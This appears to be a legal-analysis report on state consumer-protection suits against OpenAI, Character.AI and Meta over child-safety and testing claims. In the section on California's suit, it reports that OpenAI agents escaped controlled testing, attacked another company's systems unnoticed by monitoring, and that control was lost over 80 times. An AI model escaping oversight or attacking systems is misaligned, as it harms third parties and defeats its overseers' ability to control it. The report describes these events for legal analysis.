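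"Adequate" also has no agreed meaning. Florida tries to take a definition from OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the company's policy on testing for severe risks, which required experts and outside auditors to evaluate high-risk systems extensively. If OpenAI were held to its own policy, the court would not have to invent a standard. But Florida doesn't allege that GPT-4o was a high-risk system under that policy.

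The Florida Attorney General alleges that OpenAI failed to warn of its model's dangers, and cites OpenAI's 2023 technical report on GPT-4 as evidence that the company knew of them. OpenAI wrote in the report that the model might respond to unsafe requests by giving "advice on committing crimes." OpenAI could cite the same sentence to show that it disclosed the danger, but Florida has the stronger argument on deception because hardly any parents read technical reports.

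### Florida's other counts, and Sam Altman

The Florida Attorney General's fraud count against OpenAI quotes the advertisement that comes closest to "safe for teens", which is "ChatGPT helps keep teens safe by default", and alleges that consumers relied on it. Fraud is ordinarily harder to prove than deception because the state must show that OpenAI knew the statement was false and that people acted on it. The deception count does not name the advertisement, but it incorporates all of the complaint's factual allegations, so the state can still use the advertisement there.

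In its main unfairness count, Florida lists ten practices, including offering ChatGPT to children without adequate age verification, building in features that promote compulsive use, and releasing the product without adequate safety testing. In another count, Florida accuses OpenAI of collecting data from children under 13 without their parents' consent. It argues that breaking the federal children's privacy act is an unfair practice under Florida law, rather than enforcing the federal act directly.

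Florida also brings a count for unconscionability, which concerns grossly one-sided dealings. It argues that ChatGPT's terms of use are take-it-or-leave-it and that a child has no realistic chance to negotiate them. The same is true of nearly every app, so the argument may be too broad.

In its negligence and product-liability counts, Florida alleges that ChatGPT is a badly designed product that came without proper warnings. The state argues that OpenAI could have reduced the danger by leaving out the harmful features and listening to its own scientists, but it gives little detail about what the safer chatbot would look like.

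The public nuisance count covers people whom deception law leaves out. Florida alleges that a gunman consulted ChatGPT before killing two people and injuring six at Florida State University in 2025. The victims hadn't relied on OpenAI's safety claims and may never have used ChatGPT. A nuisance claim, which concerns harm to the community, lets the state seek money and a court order on behalf of the public.

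Florida sued Altman personally on every count except fraud. According to *OpenAI and the Multistate AG Investigation*, in the lawyer's newsletter theinnovationattorney, the state's consumer protection law allows this when an officer directed or knowingly permitted deceptive practices. The claim that he overruled the safety staff matters most here because it ties him to a particular product decision. If Florida can prove it, he will have trouble blaming subordinates for the company's safety failures.

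Much of what Florida says about Altman is less relevant. Its Attorney General spends several pages on accusations by former colleagues that he misled them, going back to a location-sharing startup he ran before 2012. Even if these accusations are accurate, they don't necessarily show that he misled consumers. To hold him liable for deception, Florida will need to connect him to what OpenAI told them.

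Many of the incidents also took place outside Florida. Sam Nelson, a teenager who died after allegedly getting drug advice from ChatGPT, was from Texas, and others in the complaint lived in Maine and British Columbia. Their cases may help show that ChatGPT is dangerous, but they are less useful for counting violations of a statute that protects Florida's consumers.

In June, Florida asked the court to order OpenAI to stop misrepresenting ChatGPT's risks or failing to warn of them. That order would still let teenagers use ChatGPT. Florida later asked the court to keep them off it.

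### The joint investigation and the October lawsuits

On June 12, 2026, less than two weeks after Florida sued, 42 attorneys general served OpenAI with a subpoena, according to theinnovationattorney. The same number had signed a December 2025 letter to AI companies about chatbot safeguards. *US state AGs' probe into ChatGPT adds to growing legal pressure* (Miller, 2026) reported that the subpoena was for internal documents on subjects including consumer data and the safety of minors. OpenAI said the latest version of ChatGPT had more safeguards. In a statement quoted in Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Probed by Coalition of State Attorneys General* (2026), it said it took the states' concerns "seriously" and would "engage constructively."

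Florida's complaint alleges everything except OpenAI's public statements "upon information and belief," meaning that the state believes the allegations are true but doesn't claim to know firsthand. Its footnotes cite news articles, published studies, other people's lawsuits and OpenAI's website. If the subpoena produces OpenAI's test results, a state could be much more exact about what the company knew when it ran an advertisement.

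Eight more states sued on October 14, 2026. The attorneys general of Iowa, Kansas, Nebraska and West Virginia jointly announced suits under their consumer fraud laws at the Iowa Capitol. Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho and Montana brought their own, alleging that OpenAI made misleading statements about ChatGPT's safety. *Kansas AG moves to sue OpenAI over safety of ChatGPT* (Opsahl, 2026) reports that Iowa accuses OpenAI of failing to provide proper warnings or restrictions, particularly for minors, even though ChatGPT has given false medical advice and encouraged violence and self-harm. Like Florida, Iowa draws on lawsuits by parents whose children died.

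Iowa's attorney general, Brenna Bird, built her announcement around Altman's remark to Politico that the world should "accept some bad things happening" in return for the technology's benefits. Bird replied that the attorneys general "refuse to accept that." The remark is, if anything, a fairly frank admission that the product carries risks, so it doesn't prove deception. It is useful to Iowa because it contrasts with advertising that gives parents a more reassuring message.

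The suits cover more than harm to children, ranging from ChatGPT's design to OpenAI's recent trouble with AI agents (Campbell, 2026, *Iowa, Nebraska and six other states are suing OpenAI for endangering children*). The states sued shortly after Meta agreed to pay $18 billion to settle claims over children's safety on social media (Levy, 2026, *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults*). That settlement presumably gave them some confidence that a large technology company will pay. Kris Kobach, the attorney general of Kansas, compared the joint effort to the states' lawsuits over opioids.

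Each state sued in its own courts, so eight judges could interpret OpenAI's safety claims in eight different ways. The separate cases make the litigation expensive for OpenAI, which has to win all of them to avoid liability. They also give the states more than one chance to find a court that accepts a new legal theory.

OpenAI responded to the October suits by saying that it had built "industry-leading age-specific protections" and wanted to work with states on policies for the whole industry, according to "Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI" (Tech Policy Press, October 2026). OpenAI's description of its protections is itself a safety claim. If the company advertised these protections to parents as "industry-leading", it might have to show that it had compared them with its competitors'.

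### California and the claim of controlled testing

On November 16, 2026, California sued OpenAI over assurances about its internal research. The suit came after escaped OpenAI agents attacked another AI company's systems that July.

Other states had already started questioning OpenAI. In August, 15 states demanded answers from the company, according to the Iowa Attorney General's *Attorney General Brenna Bird Leads Coalition Demanding Transparency from OpenAI* (2026). They also told OpenAI to stop the tests until it could show that it could run them in a controlled way. Later that month, Alabama subpoenaed the company to find out whether it had broken the state's Deceptive Trade Practices Act, according to the Alabama Attorney General's *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman* (2026).

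The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI misled users and the public by repeatedly assuring them that it monitored its models robustly and tested them in secure environments. It alleges that in the weeks before an attack, OpenAI missed or ignored signs that agents had escaped, and that it learned of the attack only when the victim told it days later. According to the complaint, OpenAI also admitted to the attorney general's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing.

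This part of California's case doesn't involve children, but like Florida's allegation about adequate testing, it concerns a claim about the company's process. California's allegation is stronger because "constant oversight," the state's summary of what OpenAI conveyed, has a plainer meaning than "adequate." A company that constantly oversees its tests shouldn't learn about a long cyberattack from the victim.

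The figure of 80 is harder to interpret. All 80 incidents could be serious escapes, or a broad definition could have included trivial ones, and the figure means little without knowing how many tests were run. OpenAI might argue that it was able to count the incidents because its monitoring worked. California complains that it can't settle these questions because OpenAI answered its subpoenas mostly with public information and redacted copies of a few dozen communications.

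California may find it harder to show that the assurances mattered to consumers. Someone choosing a chatbot for homework help may not care how OpenAI isolates its experiments, and the company that was attacked wasn't misled into buying anything. The state could respond that people do care whether they are paying a company that endangers the systems they depend on. It has also brought a public nuisance claim, which doesn't depend on what anyone believed about OpenAI.

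A company that tells parents it tests every new model on simulated teenagers before release would face the same kind of case that OpenAI faces in California. An investigator could ask for the test records and compare them with the promise without first deciding whether the chatbot is "safe."

### Does any state allege that the evidence was missing?

In their deception counts, Kentucky and Florida allege false statements and omissions. Neither state charges the company with lacking a reasonable basis for its safety claims, though both allege facts that could support such a charge.

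The Kentucky Attorney General alleges that Character.AI's founders, Shazeer and De Freitas, endorsed certain minimum safety objectives in a February 2022 research paper, then released the product that September without finishing the work needed to meet them. Shazeer later compared the company's approach to alchemy and summed it up as "let's try this thing." Kentucky uses these facts to argue that the founders were reckless, but the same facts would equally support a claim that the company had little basis for telling parents the product was safe.

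Florida alleges that OpenAI falsely claimed to test ChatGPT adequately, which is also different from a substantiation charge. Under the reasonable-basis theory, missing tests would count against OpenAI even if it had never mentioned testing, because it told parents that ChatGPT helps keep teens safe. Rushed testing of GPT-4o in 2024 wouldn't be enough to prove that OpenAI lacked a reasonable basis for that claim. Florida would need to know what evidence OpenAI had about the model and settings in use when the advertisement ran.

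The main reason the states haven't accused chatbot companies of making unsubstantiated safety claims is probably that only the companies know what they tested, whereas a state can learn about a dangerous conversation from a newspaper. State law may be another reason in Kentucky, but it is less likely to explain Florida's decision because Florida courts look to federal law.

The states' choice makes their cases more dramatic but harder to prove. To show that ChatGPT is unsafe for teenagers, Florida may have to prove that a chatbot caused particular deaths. A substantiation charge would avoid most of that dispute, although the state would still have to prove causation for its negligence claims. A jury will also probably care more about a teenager's death than about a missing test report. But nothing obvious prevents Florida from including both theories, as the FTC did against Firestone.

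Iowa is the best state in which to allege that a company lacked evidence for its safety claims, because it has an express rule on substantiation. Opsahl's account of the Iowa petition includes allegations of missing warnings and restrictions, but not of missing evidence.

| Suit | Statements | Omissions | Product design or conduct | Lack of evidence alleged? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kentucky v. Character.AI | Website and executives presented the product as safe | Eight undisclosed facts, including sexual conversations and weak parental controls | Human-like characters, poor age checks and filters | Not in the deception count |
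| Florida v. OpenAI and Altman | Safety, ability, human traits and adequate testing | No warning of dangers, especially to children | No adequate age verification, features that encourage overuse, rushed release | No, only falsity and omission |
| Eight states v. OpenAI (October 2026) | Misleading safety statements | Inadequate warnings (Iowa) | Inadequate restrictions on minors (Iowa) | None reported |
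| California v. OpenAI | Secure, closely monitored testing | Not a focus of the introduction | Testing dangerous models without adequate safeguards | Introduction alleges falsity |

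## Have courts accepted such cases, and what can defeat them?

At least one jury has accepted a case of this kind. In March 2026, jurors in Santa Fe found that Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, had misled New Mexico's teenagers about the risks of its platforms. The case was mostly about social media, but New Mexico sued under the same type of consumer protection statute that other states are using against OpenAI and Character.AI. Meta also raised several defenses that those companies will probably raise.

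### New Mexico v. Meta

New Mexico's attorney general, Raúl Torrez, sued Meta in December 2023 after his investigators posed as children online and recorded the sexual solicitations they received. When the trial opened in February 2026, the state's lawyer, Donald Migliori, showed jurors pairs of slides comparing Meta's public statements with what he said the company knew.

*New Mexico goes to trial to accuse Meta of facilitating child predators* (Feiner, 2026) compares some of Meta's safety claims with what its executives estimated or wrote. Meta said it didn't allow children under 13 on its platforms, but its executives estimated that children under 13 had 4 million Instagram accounts. Company officials also said youth safety was a high priority. But in a 2018 email to top executives, Mark Zuckerberg objected to the phrase "Safety First" because it would put free expression second. "Keeping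 people safe is the counterbalance and not the main point," he wrote.

The First Judicial District Court's *Findings of Fact, Conclusions of Law, and Judgment, Order, and Decree* (2026) cites more of Meta's internal documents. In a June 2019 test, the company found that 26% of the people it recommended to "groomers" were teenagers. An employee wrote in 2020 that the "People You May Know" feature was responsible for 80% of the rule-breaking connections between adults and minors. By 2022, Meta had estimated that 18.3% of Instagram's weekly teenage users showed signs of problematic use.

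Meta's main defense was that it had admitted its systems were imperfect. "Meta disclosed this, it did not deceive anyone," its lawyer Kevin Huff told the jury (Poritz, 2026, *Meta Says Child Safety Isn’t Guaranteed in New Mexico AG’s Trial*). He conceded that many children under 13 lie about their age to get accounts, but said the company wasn't hiding it. Huff also attacked the undercover evidence. He said investigators had used a real woman's photograph without telling her and had listed a supposed 13-year-old as an adult to get around Meta's safeguards, according to the Albuquerque Journal's *New Mexico claims Meta ‘puts profits over safety’ as trial begins*. A state that tests a chatbot with fake teenage accounts can expect similar attacks on its evidence.

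New Mexico had to prove more than the FTC would, because its statute covers only misleading statements that a company makes knowingly. The jurors still needed only a day to find Meta liable for willfully engaging in unfair or deceptive practices, and in "unconscionable" ones that took advantage of children's inexperience. The judgment doesn't identify which statements they found misleading, so nobody can cite the verdict as proof that a particular phrase is unlawful.

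The judge, Bryan Biedscheid, had split the case in two and kept most of the evidence about statewide harm out of the jury trial. Jurors heard from psychiatrists and school officials but didn't have to decide whether Instagram had caused a mental health crisis in New Mexico. That is encouraging for states that want to avoid having to prove that a chatbot caused a death.

### How the jury reached $375 million

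New Mexico's statute allows a penalty of up to $5,000 per violation, so the total depended on how the jurors counted violations. The state wanted to count every teenage user once for each of two types of violation. It multiplied $5,000 by 208,700, the average number of teenage users, and then by two, for a total of more than $2 billion (Dinzeo, Hughes and Swift, *Meta faces $375m penalty as jury finds liability*, 2026). Meta wanted one penalty per misleading statement or violation (*Jurors wade through evidence in Meta trial about social media risks*, The Star, 2026), which would have capped the penalty for a hundred misleading statements at $500,000.

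Biedscheid chose a method in between. He told the jurors to count the people under 18 in New Mexico who used a platform because they weren't properly informed of the alleged risks, or who would have stayed away if they had been. The jurors found 37,500 violations of each type and imposed the maximum penalty for all 75,000, for a total of $375 million. If the state's figure for teenage users was right, the jurors counted about 18% of those users. How they chose that share isn't public.

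The same method would produce very different penalties in other states. If a court counted one violation for each of 37,500 teenagers on a single claim, the maximum penalty would be $375 million in Florida and $75 million in Kentucky.

A second New Mexico case against Meta, over privacy and other matters, led to a far larger penalty under the same statute. In October 2026 Judge Francis Mathew ordered the company to pay $25 billion, according to *'No corporation is too powerful'* (Hendricks, 2026). A jury had found about 43.9 million violations, or roughly 21 for every resident of the state. At $5,000 per violation the penalty would have been nearly $219.5 billion, but Mathew reduced the rate to about $570. Meta had argued that a massive fine would violate the state and federal constitutions' bans on excessive fines. Meta paid 46 other states and two territories a total of $459 million to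 settle their versions of the case.

### The August order

Biedscheid decided the second half of the child-safety case without a jury. On August 6, 2026, he ruled that Meta had created a public nuisance and ordered it to pay another $567 million into a fund, including $420 million for treatment. IAPP's *New Mexico decree treats social media as a digital superfund site* compares this payment to the cost of cleaning up pollution and distinguishes it from the jury's penalty for past misconduct. The state had proposed a 15-year program, but Biedscheid allowed five years and reduced the amount further because other companies share the blame.

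Meta argued that its published reports told people about the risks. Biedscheid found the reports inadequate, partly because app users had to go through a menu, the help section and the community guidelines to reach them. An expert also testified that the reports measured how well Meta detected problems, not how often teenagers encountered them. A chatbot company could make the same mistake by publishing the number of dangerous conversations its filter caught, which leaves out the ones it missed.

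Meta must now show users a banner linking to safety information, once a month for adults and once a week for minors. It must also show new users under 18 a daily screen about safe use for their first 30 days.

The order also requires Meta to prevent its chatbots from having romantic or sexualized conversations with New Mexico users under 18, and to stop adults from using them to simulate such conversations with a minor. Biedscheid was unimpressed by Meta's "exasperated surprise" that people weren't using the chatbots as instructed. Meta had spent much of the trial describing how teenagers get around its safety tools, so he thought it should have expected them to misuse chatbots too. Other chatbot companies may find it equally hard to argue that a teenager's misuse was unforeseeable.

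Biedscheid was much more cautious about age checks. He called age verification the key to making the platforms safe, but concluded that the federal children's privacy rule prevented him from ordering Meta to collect personal data from children to establish their ages. He mostly adopted Meta's proposals, which he described as "far from ideal or sufficient." Meta has two years to try to develop a model that predicts which users are under 13. OpenAI could use this part of the ruling to explain why its age prediction makes mistakes, but the ruling wouldn't excuse an advertisement that failed to mention those mistakes.

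Meta said it would appeal the March verdict. Fox Business' *New Mexico court orders Meta to pay $567M* reports that the company also said it would appeal the August ruling. Torrez expects an appeal in the privacy case as well, and thinks it could take three or four years. These judgments are good evidence of what a jury or trial judge will accept, but a higher court could still reverse them.

### Meta's settlement with the other states

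Less than three weeks after the August ruling, Meta agreed to settle with nearly every other state. The agreement ended a federal trial in Oakland, California, that had begun the week before. According to Law360's *Meta Makes $17B Deal With States Over Child Harms*, the trial was about whether Meta had hidden or downplayed its platforms' harm to minors.

The Associated Press' *Meta reaches $18B settlement with states over teen social media addiction* (2026) puts the payment at up to $18 billion, while News From The States' *Meta to pay 47 states up to $17.1B* (2026) gives a lower maximum. Meta would pay over ten years. But it owes the full amount only if TikTok and YouTube make similar concessions, according to The Wall Street Journal's *Meta Reaches $18 Billion Settlement With 48 States Over Child-Safety Claims* (2026).

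Meta also agreed to change its products. ABC7 New York's *Meta settles with states in landmark social media addiction trial* (2026) reports a default limit of two hours a day for users under 18. Other protections include disabling features such as "like" counts (Ortutay, Chan and Huamani, *Meta Reaches $18B Settlement With States*). The agreement needed court approval and left lawsuits by individuals and school districts in place. Florida stayed out because its attorney general thought the terms were too weak.

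The settlement creates no precedent. No judge or jury in Oakland decided whether Meta had deceived anyone, and the agreement doesn't establish which safety claims a chatbot company can lawfully make. It does show that a very large company would rather pay billions than risk a verdict, but Meta was also settling claims about addictive design, which may have worried its lawyers more.

### Section 230

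Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act protects online services from liability as the publisher or speaker of information that others provided. It has defeated many lawsuits over what users post. To use this defense, a company must show that it runs an interactive computer service, that the claim treats it as a publisher or speaker, and that the information came from someone else.

A misleading advertisement seems to fall outside this protection because the company wrote it. But two decisions of the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, show that the wording of a safety promise can matter greatly.

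*Estate of Bride v. Yolo Technologies* (2024) concerned an app that let teenagers send each other anonymous messages through Snapchat. Yolo told users that it would ban people who behaved inappropriately and reveal the identity of anyone who sent harassing messages. Carson Bride, a 16-year-old, received abusive messages on the app and died by suicide in 2020. Hours before his death, he had searched online for how to find out who sent them. His family and several other teenagers alleged that Yolo never kept its promise to unmask harassers. The court allowed their misrepresentation claims to go ahead because those claims sought to hold Yolo to its promises. It dismissed their claims that the app was defectively designed because those would have made Yolo responsible for what its users wrote.

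In *Doe v. Grindr* (2025), by contrast, the Ninth Circuit held that Section 230 barred a claim that a company had misrepresented its app's safety. A 15-year-old boy joined Grindr, a dating app for adults, by saying he was over 18, and adult men he met through it sexually assaulted him. He sued, alleging among other things that Grindr had misrepresented its app as a "safe and secure environment." The court reasoned that this was a general description of how Grindr moderated its service, not a specific promise.

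The distinction comes from the earlier case *Barnes v. Yahoo* (2009). A Yahoo employee had personally promised a woman that the company would take down fake profiles of her. The Ninth Circuit allowed her to sue over the broken promise, although Section 230 would have protected Yahoo if it had simply left the profiles up. A company takes on a new duty when it makes a definite promise, but under *Grindr*, not when it merely calls its service safe.

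States have a fairly good answer to *Grindr*. The boy wanted compensation for what other users had done to him, but an attorney general can seek a penalty for the misleading statement. Grindr could have avoided that liability by changing its advertising, without moderating users. State courts also don't have to follow the Ninth Circuit's interpretation of a federal statute, though many will find it persuasive.

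The New Mexico Department of Justice says it designed its case to avoid Section 230 by targeting Meta's own conduct rather than suing the company as a publisher. Judge Biedscheid agreed that Section 230 didn't bar the nuisance claim, because that claim concerned the platforms' design rather than users' posts. He acknowledged that he had found no binding precedent close enough to guide him, and relied on decisions from other courts. One was *Lemmon v. Snap* (2021), about a Snapchat filter that displayed a user's speed and allegedly encouraged teenagers to drive dangerously.

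Section 230 still limited what Biedscheid ordered Meta to do. He refused to restrict autoplay, infinite scroll or the recommendation algorithm, partly because those features determine how users see other people's content. A state could likewise win a case against a chatbot company but get less than it asked for.

### Is a chatbot's answer somebody else's content?

Section 230 is a much weaker defense for a chatbot company if the company itself produced the harmful words. Under the statute, anyone responsible "in whole or in part" for creating or developing information counts as a provider of it. ChatGPT generates its own sentences, so OpenAI looks at least partly responsible for them. During a Supreme Court argument in 2023, Justice Neil Gorsuch suggested for much the same reason that Section 230 doesn't cover AI-generated content, but his remark wasn't a ruling.

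A company could reply that the user wrote the prompt and that other people wrote the text the model learned from. The first point has some force when a user asks for a particular sentence and the chatbot repeats it. The second would also excuse newspaper columnists, who learn to write from other people's work but are still responsible for their columns.

Some products are harder to classify. A chatbot that quotes a web page is passing on someone else's content, and Section 230 might protect that part of the answer. On Character.AI, a user may have written a character's description and opening line, while the company's model generates the replies. The company has a plausible defense if a character introduces itself as a licensed therapist because its creator wrote that line, but a weaker one if the model made up the license number.

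*Grindr* is less helpful to OpenAI than it first appears. The Ninth Circuit protected Grindr's description of its moderation because the danger came from other users. When the danger comes from the chatbot's own answers, a promise of safety describes the company's product, much as Firestone's slogan "The Safe Tire" did.

### Puffery

Even if Section 230 doesn't apply, a company can argue that its words were too vague for anyone to rely on. Courts generally ask whether a claim is specific and measurable. The statements below, all but the last from OpenAI, run from the vaguest to the most specific.

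| Statement | Evidence that could contradict it | Strength of the puffery defense |
|---|---|---|
| "Safety is core to our mission" | Internal messages that rank safety below other goals | Strong if the sentence stands alone |
| "ChatGPT helps keep teens safe by default" | Tests showing that the default settings reduce few risks | Uncertain |
| "Industry-leading age-specific protections" | A comparison with competitors | Weaker, because a comparison is possible |
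| "Always-on teen safety protections" | Teenagers' accounts that don't have the protections | Weak |
| "Parents will be notified" (an invented example) | Records of alerts that the company should have sent and didn't | Very weak |

OpenAI's real statements about notification are more careful than the invented one, and each qualification leaves a state with less to disprove.

Meta lost the New Mexico privacy case over a promise much like the one in the bottom row. After the Cambridge Analytica scandal, in which a political consulting firm obtained millions of users' data, Facebook said it would tell users when apps had misused their information. According to Hendricks, it notified users about two apps out of thousands. The judge could check the promise against that count without having to decide what "privacy" means.

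"Safe" falls in the middle of the scale. Firestone lost a case over the word because a meaningful share of buyers took it literally. In *L.A. Taxi Cooperative v. Uber Technologies* (2015), taxi companies sued Uber for advertising "the safest rides on the road." Uber called this puffery, but a federal judge in California refused to dismiss the claim because a reasonable customer could conclude that an Uber was measurably safer than a taxi. Uber had also described its background checks in detail, which made the slogan more believable. A state could make the same argument about OpenAI's lists of protections.

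OpenAI could argue that "helps" makes its claim more modest than Uber's or Firestone's, and that no parent expects software to eliminate every danger. A judge might well accept this, but whether consumers would take a claim seriously is often a question of fact. If the judge leaves that question to a jury, the company loses its chance to end the case cheaply.

Mission statements are hard to challenge as deceptive. The Zuckerberg email shows how a state might do it, though few states will find such useful evidence. If a company says that it puts safety first and its chief executive has privately rejected that phrase, the statement starts to look like a false description of how the company makes decisions.

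### The First Amendment

After the POM Wonderful decision, a chatbot company would gain little by arguing that it had a constitutional right to run a misleading advertisement. Its constitutional arguments are stronger for statements that aren't clearly advertising and for the chatbot's answers.

Many of the statements in Kentucky's complaint come from interviews and podcasts. The judge in the Uber case excluded Uber's remarks to journalists because they were part of news coverage on a matter of public concern. A company could similarly argue that a chief executive discussing AI on *60 Minutes* is taking part in public debate. States can respond that executives also use interviews to reassure customers. In the New Mexico privacy case, the 26 deceptive statements included many by Zuckerberg and Meta's former chief operating officer, Sheryl Sandberg.

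Opinions about disputed science also get strong protection. In *ONY v. Cornerstone Therapeutics* (2013), one drug company sued another over a journal article comparing their treatments for premature infants. The Second Circuit, a federal appeals court in New York, held that conclusions about an unsettled scientific question were closer to opinion than fact, so long as the authors hadn't falsified their data. The court thought scientists should settle such disputes by publishing more research.

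Scientists also disagree about whether social media harms mental health. Meta's experts testified in New Mexico that studies hadn't definitively established that it does. Biedscheid found the state's experts more convincing, but that doesn't make the other view deceptive. If OpenAI wrote that researchers haven't shown that chatbots make teenagers lonelier, it would probably be expressing a protected opinion.

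The protection is much weaker when a company describes its own evidence. "Our research found no harm" is a statement of fact, and it is false if the research did find harm. The Supreme Court held in *Omnicare* (2015) that even a sincere opinion can mislead investors if the speaker omits facts that show how little supports it. A state could apply that reasoning to a company that said it was confident in its safeguards but did not disclose a failed test.

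*Garcia v. Character Technologies* is the best-known ruling on whether a chatbot's answers are speech. Megan Garcia, Sewell Setzer's mother, sued Character.AI's operator. The company argued that the First Amendment barred the suit, comparing its chatbot's answers to films and video games. In May 2025, Anne Conway, a federal judge in Florida, wrote that she was "not prepared" to hold that the output was speech at that stage. She thought the company had failed to explain why words strung together by a language model should count as speech. But she allowed the company to assert its users' right to receive speech, so the issue could have come up again later.

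Conway also let Garcia's claim under Florida's deceptive practices statute proceed. The decision won't help Florida's suit against OpenAI very much, because Conway was deciding only whether the complaint was good enough to continue. Garcia's case settled in January 2026, so no appeals court will review Conway's reasoning.

Conway's reluctance makes sense at such an early stage, but other courts may not share it, since people read a chatbot's answers for ideas and information, as they read a book. But a company that calls the answers its own speech weakens its Section 230 defense, which requires the words to be someone else's. It could argue the two defenses in the alternative, though a judge would probably notice the tension between them.

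If courts treat a chatbot's answers as speech, states will find it harder to win on allegations like Kentucky's that characters claim to be real people. Claims over advertisements for parental controls would be unaffected.

The First Amendment also limits what a court can order after a state wins. A court can generally require a business to disclose uncontroversial facts relevant to its product, but an order to recite one side of a scientific dispute is harder to defend. Biedscheid seems to have had this limit in mind when he wrote that Meta's new screens were not meant to be "a requirement for frightening" and asked for a straightforward account of the risks and the tools for dealing with them.

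### Materiality and disclaimers

A company can also argue that its safety claims didn't influence anyone. In the privacy case, Meta objected that the state had never shown that any New Mexican saw the statements, relied on them or was harmed by them. But Meta lost, and the judge found that it had "systematically broadcast" its lies to the public, according to Law360's *Meta Owes $25B After NM Data Privacy Trial*.

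The argument may do more to reduce a penalty than to defeat a case. In the child-safety trial, Biedscheid instructed the jurors to estimate how many teenagers would have behaved differently with better information, and their estimate was far below the state's. OpenAI could argue that most teenagers use ChatGPT for homework and have never read its page for parents.

That argument is weaker when a company aims its claims at parents. A parent who believes that ChatGPT will send an alert in an emergency may let a fourteen-year-old use it unsupervised, even if the child doesn't care about alerts. To count these families, a state would need a different instruction from New Mexico's, one based on how many parents would have refused permission or watched more closely.

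Companies can also point to their terms of service. When Adam Raine's parents sued OpenAI over his death, the company answered in November 2025 that he had broken its terms, which required users under 18 to have a parent's permission and prohibited bypassing its safety measures. It also said that ChatGPT had urged him more than 100 times to seek help. These points are more relevant to who was responsible for his death than to whether OpenAI's advertising misled other parents, few of whom will have read the terms.

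Two Ninth Circuit decisions about packaging suggest when a disclaimer might work. In *Williams v. Gerber Products* (2008), the front of a package of children's snacks showed fruit that the snacks didn't contain. The court held that shoppers shouldn't have to check the small print on the side to discover the truth. But in *McGinity v. Procter & Gamble* (2023), the front of a shampoo bottle said "Nature Fusion," which could mean many things, and the court allowed the company to rely on the back label to explain it.

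On this reasoning, a company might use a help page to clarify "helps keep teens safe," because the phrase is ambiguous, but not to qualify an unambiguous promise that parents will be notified. Vague claims would then have two protections, because courts might treat them as puffery or let fine print explain them. The FTC is less willing to excuse misleading headlines.

Meta's disclosures were public and, in places, fairly frank, but they didn't persuade the jury. A disclaimer is most useful where parents will see it before they rely on the claim, such as on the screen where they link their account to their child's.

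### Which claims are easiest to reach?

Claims about specific features are the easiest to enforce. *Bride* is a direct precedent for enforcing a specific promise, and a court can compare the promise with what the product did. If OpenAI claimed that ChatGPT sends parents alerts and the alerts didn't arrive, it would have few legal defenses.

Numerical claims are rarely puffery, but a company can defend one by choosing a favorable definition of an unsafe answer, unless it has published a definition that rules this out. Process claims, such as a claim that a company tested its own model, are also factual, and Section 230 has little to do with them. The difficulty is getting the records, as California has found with OpenAI's answers to its subpoenas.

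Cases over general safety claims are much less certain to succeed. The court in *Grindr* protected some claims of this kind, while the court in *Firestone* condemned others. The result may therefore depend on whether a judge thinks a chatbot is more like the dating app in *Grindr* or the tire in *Firestone*. The tire is the better comparison when the danger comes from the chatbot's own answers.

Mission statements are the hardest claims to prove deceptive. A state has to show that a sentence about a company's values made a definite claim to parents, and that the company's decisions contradicted it. Even with Zuckerberg's email and years of internal research as evidence in New Mexico's case, the verdict doesn't show whether the jurors found Meta's statements about its priorities deceptive.

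## What evidence might regulators demand?

No regulator appears to have published a test that a chatbot must pass before its maker can call it safe for children. But officials have described much of the evidence they want in a letter from 42 attorneys general and in new state laws. Older rules for medicine bottles and health products suggest how officials might turn those descriptions into a test.

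### The December 2025 letter

In a letter to OpenAI, Meta, Google and other AI companies, 42 attorneys general (2025) made sixteen demands. Most concern "sycophantic and delusional outputs," meaning answers that flatter or mislead users, including by posing as human. Only a few mention children. Several demands, such as recalling dangerous products and keeping revenue goals out of safety decisions, closely match a list that Georgetown Law (2025) published a month earlier.

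The demands aren't binding. The attorneys general wrote in their letter that companies "should" make the changes, and asked them to commit by January 16, 2026. But they warned that inadequate safeguards may violate state law, so a state could later use the letter to show that a company knew about the danger. Kentucky, which signed the letter, sued Character.AI eight days before the deadline.

California is not among the signatories listed in *AG Sunday Leads Coalition of 42 Attorneys General* (Pennsylvania Attorney General, 2025), but in September 2026 it enacted some of the same ideas in SB 1119, called Adam's Law after Adam Raine. OpenAI supported the law, according to *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from 'addictive' social media* (Lecher, 2026). The table compares the letter with the law's text, as published by CalMatters (2026). Most of the law's duties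 in the table start on July 1, 2027.

| Demand in the letter | Closest duty in Adam's Law |
|---|---|
| 1. Policies on sycophantic and delusional answers, with training for the people who rate answers | None |
| 2. Safety tests before release | A written risk assessment before release |
| 3. Recall of a product whose dangerous answers the company can't stop | None |
| 4. A permanent on-screen warning about harmful answers | Periodic reminders to children that they are talking to an AI |
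| 5. Policies against manipulative design | A ban on manipulative design in the safety controls |
| 6. Separation of revenue goals from safety decisions | None |
| 7. Named executives responsible for safety and judged partly on it | An auditor's assessment of whether senior staff have that responsibility |
| 8. Outside audits, child-safety assessments and testing by independent researchers | Outside audits of large companies, but no access for researchers |
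| 9. A public log of incidents, response times and complaint statistics | A channel for outsiders to report incidents to the company |
| 10. Notice to users who received harmful answers | Notice to a parent, if practicable, once the company knows that its chatbot's conversations led to a child's death or serious self-harm |
| 11. Public reporting on training data and known weaknesses | None |
| 12. Publication of safety test results before release | A high-level public summary of each audit |
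| 13. Complaint channels, and protection for staff who raise concerns | The incident channel, but nothing for staff |
| 14. No answers that encourage grooming, drug use, violence, self-harm or secrecy from parents | "Reasonable measures" against a similar list |
| 15. A published protocol for telling parents, police or clinicians about dangerous conversations | A crisis protocol that the company must describe publicly |
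| 16. Conversations suited to the user's age | Time limits and other default settings for users under 18 |

The attorneys general asked for "reasonable and appropriate safety tests" before release but didn't specify a sample size or a passing score. California's documentation requirements are more specific. Before a company offers a new or substantially modified companion chatbot, it must document the risks to minors, summarize the results of "any evaluation" of each kind of harm, and describe its methods. It must also take steps that reasonably reduce the risks it finds. If the company used only public benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions, it must explain why it did no other evaluation. This is sensible because a developer can train a model to do well on questions the model has already seen.

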